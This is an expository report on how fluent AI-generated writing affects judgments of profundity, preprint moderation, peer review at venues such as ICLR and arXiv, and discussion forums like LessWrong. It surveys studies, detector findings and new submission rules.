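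Sabina Minardi, an editor at the magazine *L'Espresso*, tried to interview Xun and could not find him. Andrea Colamedici, credited as the translator of Xun's book, had produced it in conversation with two AI systems. Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* (2025) reports that the newspaper *El País* withdrew its article about the book. One commenter there said the affair proved that much contemporary philosophy has no content. Another suggested that Colamedici was simply the author and had used AI as others might crib from an encyclopaedia.

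The exposure revealed something about who wrote the book but did not change the book's sentences. Cooley (2025), in *Authored Intelligence*, observes that the hidden author upset people more than the book's thesis did, and places that thesis in a tradition that includes Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). The thesis may be unoriginal, given these predecessors, but readers have evidently found a claim in it.

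Cohen's tests give a mixed result for the definition of hypnocracy quoted in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*. In the first part, rulers keep control by multiplying stories until people have no fixed point to judge from, rather than by suppressing the truth. The reverse is a different and familiar claim, that the state rules by censorship, and a historian could look for evidence of either. The second part, that "power operates directly on consciousness, creating permanent altered states", is harder to pin down because it doesn't make clear what would count as operating indirectly, or how an altered state differs from an ordinary change of mind. A reader could reach the same mixed result without knowing who wrote the book.

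The early praise doesn't prove the book is deep either, because reviewers had seen a false author biography, and an impressive source can make nonsense seem more credible. The publication of a second book under the invented name doesn't prove it either. Polity Press published Xun's *Prompt Thinking* (2026) in February 2026, this time with the experiment disclosed.

### Models as judges of profundity

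The first tests of *model judges*, language models that rate or review texts, used materials that psychologists had already used on people. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and five smaller models the 30 empty or vague statements from the second of the 2015 studies, plus ten motivational quotations and ten mundane facts. The smaller models were Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B and two versions of Llama 2 13B, one with preference training and one without. Of the ten prompts the researchers tried, one repeated the original instructions to participants, two included examples of rated statements, and seven encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

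GPT-4 gave the empty statements an average rating of 3.70 out of 5, compared with 2.56 from people. It ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order as people did. Its ratings of individual statements were also modestly related to theirs, with the average human rating rising by about 0.15 points for each extra point from GPT-4.

GPT-4's ratings look more like response bias than the susceptibility to nonsense that the paper's title suggests. It overrated quotations and mundane facts by about as much as it overrated empty statements, so its receptivity was high, but its sensitivity was not noticeably worse than people's. Most of the smaller models did overrate the empty statements in particular. Tk-Instruct was the exception, and rated even the quotations too low.

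Step-by-step reasoning did not help GPT-4, but including one or three rated examples in the prompt lowered its ratings of empty statements to the human level without affecting its ratings of the others. GPT-4 could evidently tell the statements apart once the examples showed how to use the scale. The Llama version with preference training gave higher ratings than the version without it, which fits the idea that this training encourages approval, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

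In a later student project, written up for the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, Thomas (2026) ran 600 statements through Llama 3, divided equally among literary quotations, pseudo-profound sentences and mundane observations. A simple classifier could sort the statements into these groups with 98% accuracy using only the model's internal representations. The representations differed mainly in how abstract the words were, so quotations and pseudo-profound sentences lay close together. Preference training made the groups harder to separate.

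Thomas concludes that the model has learned how profundity sounds without learning what it is, but the evidence supports a less definite conclusion. An accuracy of 98% is possible only if the representations also contain something that separates quotations from empty sentences. That could be meaning, or the difference between a novelist's vocabulary and a list of New Age buzzwords.

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev and published by the model-comparison platform Arena, is a more practical test of newer models. Its 100 questions use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Three models grade each answer by whether it rejects the question, raises some doubts or goes along with it. The 88 model configurations tested clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and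 the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time reached 48%.

The improvement was recent. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the autumn of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense questions at least half the time. Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training on problems teaches a model to work on an answer without checking whether the question deserves one.

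These scores measure whether a model objects to nonsense, which is not quite the same as whether it can recognise it. A model may recognise nonsense but answer anyway because its training rewards helpful answers. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The low scores are therefore easier to interpret than the high ones. Stronger models have come out since, but the range shows that models of the same period can differ greatly in how often they object.

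### Models as reviewers of papers

A research paper is harder to judge than a sentence because the fault may lie in how its parts fit together. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) introduced faults into the reasoning of nearly 150 full papers and examined whether automatic reviews changed in response. The two versions of each paper share a topic and a style, so a reviewer that reacts only to polish should treat them alike. As the title indicates, the reviewers failed to detect the faults. A paper with one faulty step is still far from empty, but anyone judging whether an essay is empty also needs to notice when a conclusion does not follow.

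Models may also favour papers by other models. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three model reviewers scored machine-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched human papers, and accepted them at rates 9 to 24 percentage points higher. That could be bias, or the machine-written papers could have been better. To check, the researchers asked two people to judge each of the 15 pairs in which the models had most strongly favoured the machine's paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the machine's in 10, with three ties. This suggests bias, but a split of 17 to 10 could easily arise by chance, and the pairs were extreme cases.

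*BadScientist* (2025) found that model reviewers accepted fabricated papers at high rates, often after raising integrity concerns in the same review. A fabricated paper is false but not necessarily empty. For detecting empty text, it is more worrying that a reviewer could notice a problem and still give it little weight in the verdict.

Models also disagree with one another. At Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI authors, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed every submission under the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.48 between their scores. GPT-5 gave the lowest scores, averaging 2.30, and a paper needed a combined average of 4.0 to reach the human reviewers. The organisers had tuned the instructions to make the models' scores resemble those of human reviewers at an established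 conference. If those reviewers favoured polished writing, this tuning may also lead a model to score it higher.

The only test of models on amateur theories has been informal. A LessWrong user asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to criticise a stranger's supposed breakthrough, then tried the same prompt on three posts that the forum had rejected, using two models for each. Two of the posts received verdicts between "not scientifically valid" and "low to moderate" validity. GPT-5 assessed the third as a measured plan, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted its components but found no justification for the claim that together they would produce general intelligence. The user also found that post hard to judge. The models could give negative verdicts, but the test included no good posts, so it doesn't show whether they would have judged those just as severely.

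### The missing experiment

The closest to a direct test on people is a survey by Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*. They asked 672 people to rate how profound they found sentences such as "Nature unfolds through the light of mortality", which came from an AI designed to produce grammatical nonsense. The article does not identify the AI as a language model. People with higher IQ scores gave lower ratings (r = −.28). The list had no meaningful sentences, so the survey measured how profound people found nonsense (receptivity) but could not measure how well they distinguished it from meaningful statements (sensitivity).

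| Study | Judges | What they judged | Sound text beside a matched empty or faulty version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | People | Origin | No |
| Milička and colleagues | People | Origin, ease of reading | No |
| Loth and colleagues | People | Origin, truth | No |
| Akpinar and colleagues | People | Origin, quality, trust | No |
| Miletić and Falk | People | Reading experience | No |
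| Erceg and colleagues | People | Profundity | No, only empty sentences |
| Herrera-Berg and colleagues | Models | Profundity | Both kinds, but not matched |
| Arena | Models | Whether a question makes sense | No, only nonsense questions |
| *LLM-REVal* | Models, then people | Quality of papers | No |
| *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* | Models | Reasoning | Yes, faulty |

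A direct experiment could use the method in the last row with human readers. Each topic would need a sound essay and an empty one of similar length, vocabulary and polish, each in a human-written and a machine-written version. Specialists would first have to confirm which essays make a recoverable argument. This step is necessary because, according to *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), some sentences that look meaningless make sense in a suitable context, while "pure nonsense", such as "settling dog transparent", does not. Readers would then rate each essay and state its main claim in their own words, because a rating alone doesn't show that they found one.

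Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers rate sound human essays 3.5 out of 5 on average and empty ones 2.7. Their sensitivity, the gap between the two ratings, is 0.8. If sound machine-written essays score 3.9 and empty ones 3.1, polish has raised both ratings equally and readers distinguish the two as well as they do in human writing. If the empty ones score 3.7 instead, sensitivity has fallen to 0.2 because polish is hiding the lack of content. Existing studies mostly compare human with machine-written text. That comparison would give higher ratings for the machine text in both cases, so it cannot show whether sensitivity has fallen.

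## What has it done to preprints and peer review?

Researchers in many fields post their papers online as preprints before peer review, in which other researchers in the same field, usually unpaid, assess papers for a journal or conference. Preprint servers such as arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computing and related fields, check each submission much more briefly. People at both stages have to decide quickly how much attention a paper deserves, and the quality of its writing was once a useful guide.

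### Why polish became less informative

Polished prose is a quality signal only if good papers have it more often than weak ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the strength of the signal. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds that a polished paper is good = odds that any paper is good × (share of good papers with polish / share of weak papers with polish)

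Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are good and 800 are weak. Writing well takes time and skill, so 80% of the good papers are polished but only 20% of the weak ones are. That makes 160 polished papers of each kind. The editor can set the unpolished papers aside and read the other 320 closely. Half of those will be good, compared with a fifth of all the papers received.

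Then language models make polish almost effortless. Now 96% of the good papers and 90% of the weak ones are polished, so the ratio of the two rates falls to about 1.07. Of the 912 polished papers, 192 are good, or 21%, which is hardly better than picking papers at random. The editor has nearly three times as many papers to read and finds only 32 more good ones, though no paper's content has become worse.

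The ratio can also fall below 1. If people who write weak papers rely on models more heavily, an elaborate, machine-written style might appear in 90% of weak papers and 60% of good ones. The style would lower the odds that a paper is good from 1:4 to 1:6, making it a mild warning sign.

### Complex prose in 2.1 million preprints

The best-known evidence that a signal has reversed comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: about 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

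The researchers could not observe who had used a model, so they inferred it from word choice. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later paper as model-assisted if the vocabulary of its abstract was close enough to that of the rewrites.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence). A text with 1.5 syllables per word and 20 words per sentence scores about 60, and one with 2 syllables per word and 25 words per sentence scores about 12. They reversed the sign so that a higher number means more complex writing. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether papers posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

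Model-assisted papers had more complex writing on average on all three servers. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of a model, but less likely if they were model-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal when they replaced the Flesch score with syllables per word, participial clauses or promotional language. They also found it in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, where they used reviewers' scores to measure quality.

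In Oppenheimer's experiments, needlessly long words made authors seem less intelligent. This does not contradict the result for human-written papers, because Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers, not different wordings of the same text. Authors who write complex prose without help may be better trained or work on harder subjects, so their papers could do well even if reviewers dislike the style.

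Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine prose often disguises weak research. This is plausible, but the data fit at least two other explanations. Reviewers may have recognised the style and marked the papers down for it. In other research, reviewers gave less credit to submissions they suspected of AI use. The ICLR scores cannot rule this out, because they come from reviewers too. The detector also probably misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, so the papers it catches may come disproportionately from careless authors. If so, the result reflects carelessness more than the use of models.

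Publication is also a coarse measure of quality. A preprint from May 2024 had only about a month to be published, and a good paper can take years to appear, even though the researchers adjusted for month and field. Publication is an even poorer measure of emptiness, because a paper may also go unpublished for being wrong, unoriginal or too narrow. The study detected model use only from abstracts and covered only models available before mid-2024. It gives good evidence that complex writing no longer predicted publication in the same way, but weaker evidence about why.

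### The changing style of abstracts

Scientific prose was becoming harder to read long before ChatGPT. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, examined 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. Flesch readability scores fell gradually, and promotional words such as "novel" and "robust" became more common in all 23 fields. Both trends were especially strong from 2023, when words typical of AI writing also became more frequent.

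In October 2026, Hubarava and Ineichen published *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, an analysis of 638,937 preprint abstracts in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, the latest from April 2026. For each feature of the writing, they fitted a trend to the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and estimated how much the slope changed afterwards.

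One of their measures, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires. After November 2022, its yearly change rose by 0.54 grades in artificial intelligence, 0.55 in quantitative biology, 0.36 in statistics and 0.17 in medicine. Longer words accounted for at least 80% of this acceleration in the first three fields and 54% in medicine. But the grammar of sentences became simpler, with fewer layers of nested phrases.

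Single words were a less stable guide. "Delve", which became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, rose sharply and then declined, while "across" kept rising. Words that express caution became less common on arXiv, relative to the earlier trend, but more common in medicine.

Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute these changes to language models, because translation software, editorial habits and fashion could also have contributed. But the timing points towards models. When they tried other dates as the breaking point, November 2022 gave the largest change in slope in 19 of 20 comparisons. Readability formulas reveal little about substance, however. Cunningham and colleagues note the objection that long words and sentences are appropriate in scientific writing. A long word may be a precise technical term or a pompous substitute for a short one. A fall in cautious wording could likewise reflect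 either bolder claims or fewer routine disclaimers.

### Do researchers who use models write more papers?

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that researchers posted more papers after they apparently began using a model. The team excluded the core fields of AI, where output was already growing fast. They dated each author's adoption from the first paper with a model-assisted abstract, then compared adopters with similar authors who showed no sign of using a model. Adoption was associated with an increase in papers posted of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

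The increase was especially large for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, ranging from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was between 23.7% and 46.2%. Models may save more time for people who write in a second language, although names and institutions are only a rough guide to who those people are.

Dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper, as the study did, can make output appear to rise even if models have no effect. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that an author who posts more papers in a month has more chances to trigger the detector. If it flags 10% of papers at random, an author with one paper that month has a 10% chance of a flag, and an author with five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The month before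 the first flag contains no flagged papers, so it tends to have few papers. In the critics' simplest model, an author's average output in that month is 10% below normal, so a return to normal looks like an 11% rise.

To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with meaningless tests, such as whether an abstract contained the word "data", "paper" or "find". On average, these words produced an apparent rise in output of about 45%, compared with 43% for the rebuilt detector and about 35% for random flags. The detector also produced an apparent rise of about 12% in data from before ChatGPT existed.

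The comparison with common words exaggerates the problem, because common words flag many more papers than the detector does, and the spurious rise grows with the share of papers flagged. In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, the original team (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) report that their detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its usual threshold. By the critics' formula, that rate would produce a spurious rise of about 17%, or roughly half of the reported 36.2%. The team also found that output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the detector than with random flags at the same rate.

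The reply also includes tests that avoid the problem with dates. In one, the team identified adopters from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output had risen by 17.3%, or 25.1% under a stricter definition of model use, but without a comparison group, the rise could include changes that affected everyone. The most cautious test compared adopters with a group that included future adopters, and gave an estimated increase of about 7%. The link between model use and output therefore seems real, but probably smaller than the first estimates. The team does not claim that model use caused the increase, since researchers who are about to write more may also be more likely to try new tools.

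The criticism applies only to the finding about output. Kusumegi and colleagues compared complexity with publication by sorting papers, which did not require a date of adoption for each author, so the spurious rise cannot explain the reversal. The reversal still depends on the detector and on publication as a measure of quality.

### A record month on arXiv

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, more than in any earlier month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of new limits on submissions, gives the figure for September 2024 as 20,569, so the monthly total had almost doubled in two years.

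In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, posted in October 2026, the physicist Carlo Contaldi examined the surge without a detector, using only submission counts and public information such as lists of authors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's usual rate. Chatbots therefore had no visible effect on the number of papers in those fields during their first three years. They could still have had a modest effect on individual authors. If 15% of authors used a model and each of them wrote 17% more, the total would rise by only about 2.5%.

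The pattern changed around the end of 2025, soon after developers released models that could do long tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code for an analysis. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics was furthest above its trend, at 27%. Its submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, not counting papers that also belonged to computer science.

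More of these papers have a single author. In mathematics, single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049 between the two Septembers, or from 29% to 37% of the total. In the first nine months of 2026, there were 70% more single-author papers in mathematics and 71% more in condensed matter physics than in the same months of 2025. They also increased by 44% in quantitative biology, where the total number of papers fell slightly. Experimental particle physics, where papers usually report measurements by large collaborations, showed no similar shift towards single authorship.

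Contaldi argues that the surge in preprints is largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Theoretical particle physics grew by 21.6% in 2026, up from 4.3% the year before, while growth in experimental particle physics slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. The differences between fields do not match how widely researchers use AI tools. In the one survey Contaldi cites, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent, and economists and social scientists were the most likely. The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial, since it consists of the timing and the differences between fields, but any other cause would have to explain both.

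Submission counts cannot show how many of the papers are empty. Suppose that 5% of mathematics papers, or about 200, were empty in September 2025. If the share stayed the same, about 410 of 8,203 papers would be empty a year later, and moderators would see twice as many empty papers even though the average paper was no worse. If every additional paper were empty, about 54% of the same total would be empty.

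Models also produce sound mathematics, including the recent proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. A mathematician who once needed a collaborator for a difficult step may now complete a real result with only a model's help. Contaldi's own paper is also useful machine-assisted work. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interactions with Contaldi. The paper makes definite claims about public data, so other researchers can check them.

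arXiv has reasons for concern besides the total. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", about authors who divide one study into several papers, and about dense papers written by AI. A thin paper can contain a correct result that few people need, and a divided study can be perfectly sound. Of the three, the dense papers are the most likely to resemble pseudo-profound text, but density alone does not make a paper empty.

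### Reviews written by models

Reviewers also have more papers to deal with, and they too can use language models. The detector company Pangram analysed the public submissions and reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, appeared to be entirely machine-written. More than half of the reviews showed some use of AI, including light editing. Among the submissions, 9% appeared to be more than half machine-written, and 61% appeared to be mostly human-written.

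Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits when people worry about machine-written text. But its software labelled none of the 2022 reviews it tested, which predate most reviewers' access to ChatGPT, as entirely machine-written. Reviews written without a model are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 21%. Reviews that a model wrote from a reviewer's notes are harder to classify, because the judgement may still be the reviewer's.

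Each paper had about four reviews. If the machine-written reviews had been distributed at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). The real share could differ because reviewers with the same workload or interests may have handled similar papers, but the practice clearly affected more than a few authors.

Emi also reports that machine-written reviews were longer and gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) lists average scores of 4.4 for entirely machine-written reviews and roughly 4.1 for entirely human ones. A difference of 0.3 in one of four reviews would change a paper's average by less than 0.1. The two kinds of review may also have covered different papers, so the comparison does not establish that models are more generous. A fairer test would compare human and machine-written reviews of the same paper.

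Papers with more machine-written text received lower scores. This fits the evidence that complex model-assisted papers do badly in review, but the cause could again be either weaker research or reviewers' dislike of the style. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses found machine-written reviews harsher than human ones, so the direction of any bias in scores remains uncertain.

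A review, like a paper, can lack substance. Emi complains about long reviews that raise superficial points, such as asking for more examples or for experiments that nearly repeat those already in the paper. These requests look like criticism, but authors learn almost nothing from them and still have to reply. One author reported receiving 40 machine-written questions in a single review. This evidence is anecdotal, and Pangram did not measure how many machine-written reviews lacked useful content.

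Other reviews make false claims. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, one reviewer objected to a paper's "empty space", probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another said information was missing when it was there, and the authors withdrew the paper. Another promising paper was withdrawn after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram's software classified as entirely machine-written.

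Reviewers were already overloaded before language models existed, according to the post. Submissions had grown quickly, conferences allowed little time for reviewing, and careless reviewers faced few consequences. Tired reviewers are more likely to have a model write their reviews, so additional papers may lead to more machine-written reviews as well as more work. Contaldi doubts that unpaid reviewing can keep pace if the doubling in mathematics spreads, because the researchers writing the extra papers are also the reviewers.

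Preprint servers have a similar problem. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 requests for support from its staff and moderators, according to Boboris. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

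### Invented references

References to papers that do not exist are much easier to count than empty arguments. The Next Web's *ArXiv will ban researchers for a year if they submit papers they did not bother to read* describes a study of such references in research papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers attributed the rise to AI writing tools.

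Even the highest of these rates is below 0.4%, so nearly all papers passed the test. But an invented reference is strong evidence that an author did not check that part of the text and, if it is published, that nobody else did either. Papers with real references may contain other unchecked material, so these rates cannot be used to estimate how much careless machine text there is.

Searches for invented references also don't measure whether a paper is empty. They would miss a paper that cites only real work but never connects it into an argument.

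### Rules for preprints and conferences

arXiv tightened its rules several times within a year, and other institutions made their own changes. Most of the rules concern how a paper was produced, who submitted it or how many papers came with it, and only a few concern whether it makes a contribution.

| Institution and date | Rule | What the rule targets |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, autumn 2025 | Review articles and opinion pieces in computer science must first pass peer review | Types of paper that models write easily |
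| ICLR, for its 2026 conference | Authors and reviewers must disclose their use of models and answer for the results | Concealment, false claims and carelessness |
| arXiv, January 2026 | New authors need the endorsement of an established author in their field | Unknown submitters |
| SocArXiv, March 2026 | Authors must disclose their use of models and may not use generated text verbatim | Machine-written text, and superficial work from any source |
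| arXiv, May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked model output face a one-year ban | Obvious traces of carelessness |
| arXiv, October 2026 | Authors may submit two papers a month and have three active at once | Volume |

In autumn 2025, arXiv adopted a rule on papers that summarise or comment on a field without reporting new results. It said that language models had made such papers fast and easy to write. 404 Media reports that arXiv presented the rule as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. The rule leaves journals and conferences to judge these papers, though their reviewers are also short of time.

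The one-year ban requires very clear evidence, such as invented references or comments that a model left in the text, like a reminder to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*, 2026). A section chair must confirm the decision, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. This makes the rule fair to people who use models carefully. It also makes the ban easy to avoid, since an author who removes the comments and checks the references can still submit a paper with no substance. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

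Boboris describes the monthly limit, which took effect on 1 October 2026, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and considers what to expect of authors who use AI. She explains that before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many anyone could submit, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who submitted far more than usual.

The limit may not reduce the total by much. Contaldi calculates that 67% of the growth in mathematics came from a larger number of authors, 18% from more papers per author and 15% from smaller teams. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more papers that month, so the limit could have affected at most about that share of papers. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 submissions that month, 14% more than in all of October 2025. Submissions per weekday were at least as high as in September.

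Dietterich's complaint could still be right, because a small group could account for much of the low-quality work even if it accounts for little of the overall growth. The limit would then save moderators time without noticeably changing the total. Nobody has published the figures on rejected papers needed to test this.

In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), the biologist Prachee Avasthi objects to the principle of the limit, arguing that it ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare. Researchers with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days, and a rejected submission also counts toward their monthly limit. The objection is strongest for a productive researcher with three sound papers, who must hold one back. But arXiv cannot assess more papers without more moderators or better tools, and without a limit, careful authors face delays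 too.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, tries to judge content more directly. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), explains in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the server rejected most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators. The policy that followed lets authors use models for tasks such as translation and copy-editing if they disclose it. It also excludes superficial theories and summaries that contribute nothing, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

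SocArXiv's moderators look for grand theories with fanciful equations, untestable claims, and signs of indifference to truth. A theory of "memory gravity" with an equation for emotional mass would be an obvious case. These criteria target empty writing more directly than a limit on submissions does, but moderators have to read and understand the paper to apply them. The policy also treats many short sections and bullet points as warning signs, although a sound paper can have both. Philip Cohen wants moderators to use human judgement without spending too long on each paper, but these aims will sometimes conflict.

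ICLR uses detectors only to select cases for people to examine. It may reject, without review, papers with false claims or invented references and papers by reviewers who submit careless reviews. The penalty for careless reviews gives reviewers a reason to check what a model has written, although a vague review with no factual errors may still be hard to punish.

### Will reviewers fall back on reputation?

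Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer rely on the quality of the writing may pay more attention to an author's reputation and institution. Bayes' rule shows why this would be tempting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of papers from famous laboratories are good, compared with 10% from unknown authors. Suppose also that polish is equally common in good papers from both groups, and that the same is true of weak papers. When polish was four times as likely in good papers as in weak ones, a polished paper by an unknown author had a 31% chance of being good, while an unpolished paper from a famous laboratory had a 14% chance, so good writing could outweigh a lack of reputation.

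With the later figures, where 96% of good papers and 90% of weak ones are polished, the order reverses. The unknown author's polished paper has an 11% chance of being good, while the famous laboratory's unpolished one has a 21% chance. A reviewer who knows only who wrote each paper and whether it is polished would be right to favour the famous laboratory. This hurts unknown authors with good papers, who have lost one of the few ways to stand out before anyone reads their argument.

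The warning is a prediction, and Kusumegi and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers had changed their behaviour. The 24-country experiment with the scientist and the guru gives the warning some support. arXiv's new endorsement rule is also a step in this direction. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough for a first submission, but since 21 January 2026 newcomers have needed an established author to endorse them. The old rule also depended on affiliation, so the change partly replaces one form of pedigree with another. A student at a well-connected department will find an endorser more easily than an independent researcher.

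Models can remove the disadvantage of imperfect English for researchers who write in a second language, and Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among researchers at Asian institutions. But second-language writers also have the most to lose if reviewers respond by trusting familiar names and universities, because being less well known could then hold them back instead. ICLR offers some protection by hiding authors' names from its reviewers, but people choosing what to read on a preprint server can see them.

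Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that software could help by checking methods and claims, so that reviewers don't have to rely on polished writing or an author's background. Language models used as reviewers have so far missed faulty reasoning and accepted fabricated papers, so they are a poor substitute for someone who follows the argument. They may be more useful for narrow tasks with a definite answer, such as checking that a reference exists or that the numbers in an abstract match those in the results.

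## What has it done to research forums and to discussion of AI alignment?

Some research communities argue largely on public forums, where people can publish a post the day they finish it and readers judge it afterwards. Two of these forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, host a good deal of the discussion of *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI, in 2009. It was nearly defunct by 2016, but a new team revived it, and Lightcone Infrastructure now runs it together with the AI Alignment Forum. The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism and serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

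Readers on both forums vote on posts, and the total, called karma, helps decide how many other people see each one. New posts have no votes, so the system depends on readers who are willing to try unknown authors. The EA Forum's moderators worry about wasting these readers' time, because they have seen many posts that look worth reading but contain no ideas, or only a few bullet points' worth surrounded by padding. Most of the rules that the two forums have adopted, however, concern who or what wrote the text rather than how much it says.

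### What arrives each day

LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first submission. They also publish the submissions they reject, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), one moderator estimated that the site received four or five machine-written posts a day and called them clearly worse than the other posts.

In July 2025, Raemon, also a moderator, reported a higher figure in *Raemon's Shortform*, of 10 to 20 new users a day who believed they had discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. A colleague soon used a table to correct this to about eight a day, up from an average of less than one. Raemon found the corrected figure hard to reconcile with the moderators' workload. They had about 30 users to deal with each morning and rejected more than half of them, perhaps over three-quarters,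 as "slop", a common word for low-quality machine text. The table left out comments, and Raemon may have lumped several kinds of user together. For comparison, one user counted 507 published posts in February 2026, or about 18 a day.

Chatbots seem to have sent some of these people to LessWrong. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested the site. LessWrong's numbers are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is elsewhere. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, written at Raemon's request, lists new "frameworks" for AI alignment, often themed around evolution or recursion, among the typical products of these conversations.

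Eight months later, Raemon saw fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more that imitated machine-learning experiments. The people posting them often had a degree in another field and had worked with ChatGPT for months. A post might describe an ablation (switching off part of a model to see what changes) or an experiment on the "residual stream" (the running set of numbers that a model's layers pass along). The posts sounded plausible but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting. Moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was genuine.

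The newer posts are harder to classify than a theory of "memory gravity", because someone may really have run the experiment and obtained a number. But readers can't work out how that number supports a conclusion about how models work, and noticing this gap takes more knowledge than spotting a grand claim about consciousness.

The EA Forum has had a similar influx. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* (2026), a daily reader complains of 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly by new users and with a single vote, and says that just reading the titles has become tiring. The reader wants to give newcomers a chance, but finds that most of the long, complicated posts with no votes are machine-written and not worth the time.

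### From vouching to labelled blocks

According to *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, LessWrong adopted its first policy on LLM use on 24 March 2025. Gwern had earlier proposed that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. With a language model, an author can break this rule by posting a reply without reading it properly.

The 2025 policy required established users who wrote with a model's help to spend at least one minute per 50 words, add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. They also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. First-time authors could not use model output at all.

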